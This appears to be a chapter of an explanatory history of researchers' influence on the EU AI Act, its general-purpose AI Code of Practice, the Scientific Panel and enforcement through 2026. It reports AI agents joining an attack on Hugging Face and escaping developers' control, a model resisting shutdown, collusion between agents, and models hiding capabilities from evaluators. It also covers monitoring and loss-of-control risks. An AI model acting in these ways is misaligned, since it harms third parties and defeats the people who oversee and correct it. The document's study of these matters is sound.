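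AI ethics researchers also wrote to negotiators. In April, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and three others published a brief with more than 50 other signatories. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* argues that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and that the Act should cover a wide range of technologies if it is to last. Gebru had criticised the Future of Life Institute's pause letter only weeks before, but she and that institute both wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI. Officials who heard from both had less reason to dismiss the demand as the concern of a single faction.

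The Parliament dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose systems as high-risk and adopted separate duties for foundation models instead. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this to the lobbying. The timing fits that explanation, but Voss's objection was reasonable, and Benifei and Tudorache needed votes from members who shared it.

Companies thought even the reduced duties were too heavy. Sam Altman said in May that OpenAI would try to comply but would leave Europe if it could not, and then withdrew the threat. About 150 European companies signed an open letter warning that the costs of compliance would widen the gap with the United States. One of its initiators was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who now advised Mistral, a new Paris company that hoped to compete with OpenAI. He wrote that the Parliament's rules would in effect ban European language models. Meta sent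 governments a 134-page document with the three institutions' texts in three columns and its own preferred wording in a fourth.

In July, the Future of Life Institute published its recommendations for the final negotiations. Unlike the institute's 2022 paper, Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, cited warnings from eminent AI researchers about the dangers of advanced systems. They answered the companies' economic argument by saying that Europe's future in AI would depend on investment in computing power, data and talent, not on regulation. They also recommended a single category of general-purpose AI that included foundation models and generative systems. The final Act uses a single category, though lawyers had their own reasons for wanting fewer overlapping terms.

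### The last negotiations

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes President Macron's open lobbying for exemptions for open-source developers such as France's Mistral. When governments asked for foundation models to be exempt, the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting, according to IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation*.

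Negotiators met again on the afternoon of 6 December. They settled the rules for general-purpose AI within the first 22 hours, then suspended the talks and came back to argue about police and national security. They announced a deal late on 8 December. Agence Europe wrote that the Parliament's approach to foundation models seemed to have prevailed.

The final Act settled the main principle by making developers' duties binding. The three governments' idea survived only as a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show that they comply. The Parliament had wanted every developer of a foundation model to identify and reduce risks, but the final Act requires this only of developers whose models pose "systemic risk".

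The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and EU governments approved it in May. To count as posing systemic risk under Articles 51 and 52, a model must have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, as *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains. The developer can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

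This kind of threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. But it is a crude measure of danger, since better methods let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing. The EU's figure is a tenth of the one California later adopted, so it covers more models. AI researchers had long used computing power to compare models, and the Future of Life Institute included a chart of it in its May 2022 paper. But the articles proposed in that paper had no such threshold, so the chart is not evidence that the EU got the idea from the institute.

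Article 53 applies to all developers of general-purpose models. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) lists four duties: to keep technical documentation, give instructions to companies that build on the model, comply with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two unless their model poses systemic risk. This exemption met much of LAION's objection. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

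The deal gave the technology companies only part of what they wanted, although Corporate Europe Observatory had claimed a few weeks earlier, in November 2023, that they had largely succeeded. Microsoft had asked negotiators to delete the Parliament's references to independent experts, and the American government had suggested that experts need be only "sufficiently" independent. The final articles let developers test their own models. Microsoft also wanted to replace "environmental impact" with energy efficiency, and the Act asks developers to document energy use but not wider environmental damage. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the copyright disclosure rules, but the Act still requires a summary of training content. Microsoft also failed to limit the transparency rules to images, audio and video, since people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot.

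### Researchers or ChatGPT?

The Act's drafters took up general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot cannot be the reason they did. The Slovenian clause, the Cambridge submission and the institute's first paper all came a year before it. The Council had also drawn up its duties for general-purpose AI before anyone outside OpenAI had seen how popular ChatGPT would be.

ChatGPT's popularity helps to explain why the final rules are as strong as they are. Until 2023 the Council was content to leave the details to the Commission, and the Parliament had not agreed on an approach. IAPP's *Europe's rulebook for artificial intelligence takes shape* connects the Parliament's new rules with that popularity. Without it, France, Germany and Italy might well have got the codes of conduct they wanted, because few voters would have noticed. The researchers' earlier work still mattered,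 because legislators who suddenly needed rules for language models already had draft articles, definitions and an argument about who should be responsible. This fits Belfield's conditions for expert influence well, since the experts were involved early and the subject then became urgent.

The Act's wording is firmer evidence of researchers' influence than the timing. The negotiators dropped Stanford's term "foundation model", but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model mentions training with "self-supervision at scale", a phrase from Stanford's definition of foundation models. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word, so people do not have to label the examples.

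A second phrase, about loss of control, appears in Recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text. One of the recital's examples of systemic risk repeats the words "unintended issues of control" from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had agreed on at a British summit a month before the negotiators reached their deal. The matching words show that the summit was the immediate source, but two academics had forced loss of control into a footnote of the 2019 guidelines five years before it appeared in an EU law. Recital 110 also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but do not bind anyone, so the subject's legal weight depends on how officials apply the duties in Article 55.

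### Did safety advocates weaken the protection of people?

Deepak P (2024), a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, argues in *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* that enthusiasm for AI safety had already influenced the Act for the worse. In his view, "safety" usually refers to unexpected or visible failures. A hiring system that discriminates may work as its owner expects, and applicants may never learn why they were rejected, so a company could call the system safe while it harms people.

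His evidence about the Act is a change in wording. He says that "safety" in the April 2021 draft mostly meant the safety of people and appeared next to health and fundamental rights. In December 2023 the Parliament announced a deal to ensure that AI in Europe "is safe, respects fundamental rights and democracy". He argues that "safe" here describes the AI, and that the protection of people has become less important.

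This evidence is weak because the second quotation comes from a press release, which has no legal force, and mentions fundamental rights immediately after safety. Also, a product such as a toy or a lift can be called safe because it does not hurt people.

Legislators added protections for fundamental rights to the Act in the same period in which they wrote its rules on systemic risk. The Parliament wanted a longer list of prohibited uses than the Commission or the Council did (Gibson Dunn, *EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act*, 2023), and it won several additions. These include bans on most systems that infer the emotions of workers or pupils, and on indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet to build recognition databases. Public bodies and some companies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. People affected by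 some high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation, and anyone can complain to a regulator. None of these protections was in the 2021 proposal. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights.

The Future of Life Institute, the main safety group, asked for stronger fundamental rights in 2021 and for a right of complaint in 2022, and it did not campaign against such protections. Deepak P could still argue that safety took up time and attention that negotiators would otherwise have spent on discrimination. The Act does have weaknesses in how it protects people, above all the exceptions that let the police use live face recognition, but governments demanded those exceptions for law enforcement. Gstrein and colleagues name France, Germany, Italy and Spain among the governments that resisted the Parliament's greater emphasis on fundamental rights. France, Germany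 and Italy also tried to free foundation models from binding rules.

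## What does the EU AI Act require now, and what part do researchers play in it?

Article 55 of the AI Act sets general duties for developers of the most capable models, but it does not specify which tests to run, how much risk is acceptable or how quickly to report serious incidents. Thirteen independent experts, several of them AI researchers, worked out those details in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Some of these researchers and many others now advise the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers. By early December it had sent them several rounds of questions but announced no fines.

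### How the experts drafted the Code

Nine of the 13 experts led the work on the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. They divided the work among three groups. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on assessing risks, Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways of reducing them, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on how companies should organise themselves.

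The nine experts had nine months and produced several drafts, taking comments from developers, civil society and other experts after each one. The third draft, which the European Commission (2025) released in March, had 16 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk, and the final text has ten. The drafters could have merged commitments without dropping their content, so the lower number does not prove that companies weakened the text. By the third draft, the drafters had also replaced numerical performance indicators with stricter reporting.

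According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. No company has to sign, but one that doesn't must show by other means that it complies. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

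Researchers had more control over the wording here than at any earlier stage of the Act. Industry held nearly half the seats on the 2018 expert group, and Commission officials then rewrote the group's guidelines as a draft law. This time the experts' own text became official. They still had to stay within what the Act allowed, and they acknowledged making difficult trade-offs.

### What the safety chapter asks developers to do

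A company that signs the chapter first writes a safety framework, a document explaining how it will manage systemic risks. Before it releases a model, it identifies the risks, analyses each of them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

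- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making it much easier for someone to build a weapon;
- loss of control of a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, especially on critical systems;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to distort what large groups or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

The drafters traced loss of control to possible causes such as self-improvement, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and attempts to gain power. Omohundro predicted all three in Memphis in 2008. The drafters also listed "colluding" with other AI systems among the tendencies developers should look for. Collusion was largely a theoretical worry in July 2025, but a year later some 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

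The Code goes further on loss of control than the Act's non-binding recital, because a signatory can't decide that the risk is too speculative to assess. It is easier than usual to explain how the idea got into the text, because Bengio, who had been warning publicly about loss of control for two years, helped write the chapter.

Discrimination, privacy and environmental damage get less weight, appearing on a longer list of examples that companies consult when they look for further risks. A company has to treat one of them as systemic only if, among other things, it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that discriminates no more than its less capable predecessors could therefore pass without a full assessment of that problem. Other parts of the Act deal with discrimination in areas such as hiring, but the EU has postponed them.

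For each of the four named risks, a company has to define measurable capability levels, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must then leave a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards fail. If the risk is too high, the company promises not to proceed, much as SB 1047 would have required in California. The Code has the same weakness as the promises companies made at the Seoul summit, because each developer still chooses its own limits. But developers now have to justify those limits in a report to the AI Office. The Office receives the report and the framework unredacted, though a company may redact the public versions.

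The Code also gives outside researchers a role that the Act's articles do not. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a new model, unless it is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable after searching early, for example through a public call. After release, they must give an adequate number of evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These terms help academics, who could otherwise lose access or be sued for publishing something embarrassing. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator may prove important, because few people have the necessary skills.

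Researchers have also helped companies with the paperwork. METR wrote a sample safety framework based on the third draft and put it in the public domain.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters of the Code, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company that made the Seoul promise, is not on the list. According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, Mistral signed even though it and other European companies had asked the EU to delay the Act by two years, which the Commission refused to do.

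Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Shah, 2025) quotes the company as saying that it supports AI safety but considers other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and the copyright rules an overreach. Signing the safety chapter was consistent with Musk's record, since he had paid for most of the first safety grants ten years earlier. It also shows that a company can object to the EU's general approach to AI and still accept the part that safety researchers cared about most.

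Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet (2025) reports in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He also shared some European companies' fear that the Code would hold back the most advanced models in Europe. The complaint about scope has some basis, since the Act's articles do not require outside evaluators. But the Code is optional, and Meta can propose a different way to meet its legal duties, though it can expect more inspections than a company that signed.

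### A worked example

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion has signed the Code and trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, which is three times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk but well below California's.

According to EUbusiness, the company must notify the AI Office without delay once it knows the model will qualify. It may also argue that its model is an exception. The people who led the drafting of the safety chapter had assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow it, and they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computing power, and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

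If the Commission rejects the argument, the company has to assess the four named risks. For cyber offence, it might define three levels: a model that can explain known weaknesses in software, one that can help an expert find new ones, and one that can break into a well-defended network by itself. It could decide not to release a model at the third level. The Code doesn't prescribe these levels, but it requires evaluators to give the model tools and computing power at least as good as a realistic attacker would have, and to try to prevent the model from hiding what it can do. The drafters suggest that evaluators will usually need at least 20 business days.

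If the model stays below the limit with a margin to spare, the company can release it. Suppose that an agent running on the model then breaks into another firm's servers. The company now has to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Its main deadlines are these:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify the AI Office about the model | Without delay |
| Complete the safety framework | Within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release |
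| Send the framework to the AI Office | Within five business days of completing it |
| Send a report on the model | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |
| Update the report | At least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Report the cybersecurity breach | Within five days of learning that the model was involved |
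| Send a final report on the breach | Within 60 days of resolving it |

Companies have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breaches of fundamental rights. The Code has no separate deadline for loss of control. If a model resists shutdown in a laboratory and harms nobody, the company should consider that in its risk assessment but may not have to report it. The Code still covers more than SB 53, because a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would clearly count as a cybersecurity breach even though it injured nobody.

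Another limitation is that the deadlines start only when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this after Hugging Face had detected the July attack. A company that monitors its agents badly therefore has more time to report, although the poor monitoring could itself break the Act.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)), so the 3% applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. One with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover, so the fixed amount is much harder on small developers. California's maximum is much lower, at $1 million per violation. For the largest companies, however, the Commission's power to restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market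 may be a greater threat than the fine.

### Researchers' official posts

The Act also created a Scientific Panel of independent experts. In June 2026 the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members for renewable two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They advise the AI Office and national authorities on which models pose systemic risk and how to test them.

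The Panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk without waiting for officials to ask. If at least 20 of its 60 members (one third) agree, it can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). But the AI Office can refuse the request, and the Panel cannot order a company to do anything.

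Panel members may not work for a developer of general-purpose models or have a contract with one, and the Commission publishes their interests (Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*). This rule sensibly guards against the conflicts of interest that complicated the debate over SB 1047, but it also excludes many of the people who know the most advanced models best. The Commission also had to balance nationalities, with no more than three members from any country, so it could not choose the 60 members on expertise alone.

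The Panel's members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge as their chair. He helped organise the AISafety and SafeAI workshops in 2019 and co-wrote the Cambridge submission on the draft Act two years later. José Hernández-Orallo, another member, did both too. Bengio, Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who led work on the Code's safety chapter, are also on the Panel. According to the University of Cambridge, five of the 60 members are current or former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

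The Commission also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes his job as supporting scientific work on general-purpose models, including how to test them. Abate is also listed as a member of the Panel, even though the Panel is supposed to advise the Office independently.

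This continuity is good evidence that researchers who once had to reapply every year for a room at a conference now have an official way to reach a regulator. It also means that people who understand the reasoning behind the Code can help officials apply it. The disadvantage is that the Panel may be slow to notice a flaw in the chapter that three of its members helped to write.

In October 2026 the Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves. Four weeks later the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, some of them about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The timing and the shared subject suggest that the Panel's discussion influenced the questions. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had called the meeting, so her officials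 may already have planned the questions.

The same caution applies to a claim in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the AI Office followed the experts' advice when it asked companies about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The Office sent questions on those subjects in August, well before the special meeting. The Panel had already met once by then, but there is no public record of what it recommended.

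### Enforcement since August 2026

The enforcement powers took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them (Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026)).

Researchers and civil-society groups had already written to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen, asking them to use the powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years, according to Joana Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission had reasons to be careful. It had just announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, and President Trump had accused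 the EU of "robbing" American companies.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, very probably on the 24th. Mätzler gives that date and quotes the title of the request in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose firm represents developers, so he is likely to have seen the document. A law-firm note on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday.

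One group of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered their security, use of outside evaluators and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. The second group deals with copyright more than safety, but it is a useful test of whether companies will answer a regulator that can fine them for ignoring it.

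In October, the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent both companies further questions on Friday 6 November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she says the Commission had received incident reports but lacked complete information, and wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

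That is a serious weakness in a system that relies on developers to report their own failures. In November, supporters of an open letter to EU leaders, including Stuart Russell, asked the EU to build up its ability to check what companies say about their computing power and test results. They also wanted officials to go beyond asking questions and use all their powers if necessary, including evaluating models themselves, imposing fines and removing models from the market.

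Uuk (2026) summarises the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Future of Life Institute publishes this newsletter, the main one on the Act, and runs a widely used website with the text of the law and the Code. The institute is an interested party, because it campaigned for the rules on general-purpose AI and wants the Commission to enforce them strictly. Risto Uuk co-wrote its 2023 recommendations to the negotiators. His summaries are useful and link to the original documents, but the institute chooses which developments to report.

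The Commission may also have to defend its view of what the law covers. Some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market, which would exclude systems that a company is still testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. A company could answer that it never chose to offer the escaped model to anyone. This defence would be weaker for OpenAI, because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code, in which they promise to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release. The Code isn't law, but having signed it, they would find it awkward to argue that they had no responsibility for their tests.

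Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. They think it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a formal investigation or found that either company broke the law.

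This slow pace may be partly due to a shortage of staff. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 people in July, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more people to the Office if the EU's 2027 budget funds them. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 in the safety unit alone and about 200 for the Act as a whole. They wanted the Office to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which offers unusually high pay for a government body and sends recruiters to California. They also thought the Office needed a unit to follow the latest research, because its staff were too busy with urgent deadlines.

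The Commission has acted on at least one of their other requests, a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. The AI Office had opened a confidential reporting tool by August 2026. It is also building secure facilities where its staff can test the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These facilities could reduce its dependence on what companies report, if it can hire enough people to run them.

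Virkkunen has described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act, although that requirement comes from the Code. If the Commission treats the Code as the normal standard, the researchers' text will in practice apply to companies such as Meta that never agreed to it. Meta could challenge this in court, and a judge would have to decide how much legal weight the voluntary Code has.

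### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

While the Commission was preparing to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, EU legislators were delaying the Act's rules for most high-risk uses of AI. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The AI amendments entered into force in July 2026, a few days before the original deadline.

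| Rules | Date on which they apply |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| New bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027, moved from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028, moved from August 2027 |

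The best argument for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure, for instance, but companies need standards to know how much accuracy is enough and how to measure it. They also need organisations that can carry out the checks. The Commission's original proposal tied the delay to the readiness of both, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Without standards, a small company might spend heavily on a system for managing risk and later find that it had misjudged what the Act requires. National authorities also need time to prepare. In August 2026 the Commission was still reminding governments to appoint and adequately fund them.

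The case against the delay is that companies already use these systems. If a recruitment program rejects people because of their age or ethnic origin, the delay lets this continue for 16 more months without the rules. Existing laws against discrimination still apply, but applicants will find them hard to use if nobody has to document how the program works. The delay also favours companies that did not prepare over those that spent money to meet the first deadline. In 2025 the EU rejected calls for a two-year delay, but it changed its mind a few months later, so companies have reason to expect that more lobbying will produce another delay.

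The lack of standards probably justified some delay for the more technical requirements. It is a much weaker reason to postpone duties that do not depend on standards, such as assessing effects on fundamental rights. For that assessment, public bodies and companies need a clear form more than an engineering standard. The AI Office has drafted a form and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, but the duty does not begin until December 2027.

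The Omnibus did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, so the rules closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers are in force, while many of those closest to the concerns of AI ethics researchers are not. This difference matters whether or not anyone planned it. Bengio and his colleagues had finished the Code by July 2025, so developers of general-purpose models could not say that they were still waiting for instructions. The bodies writing the standards for high-risk systems had more to cover, from exam marking to medical devices, and had not finished.
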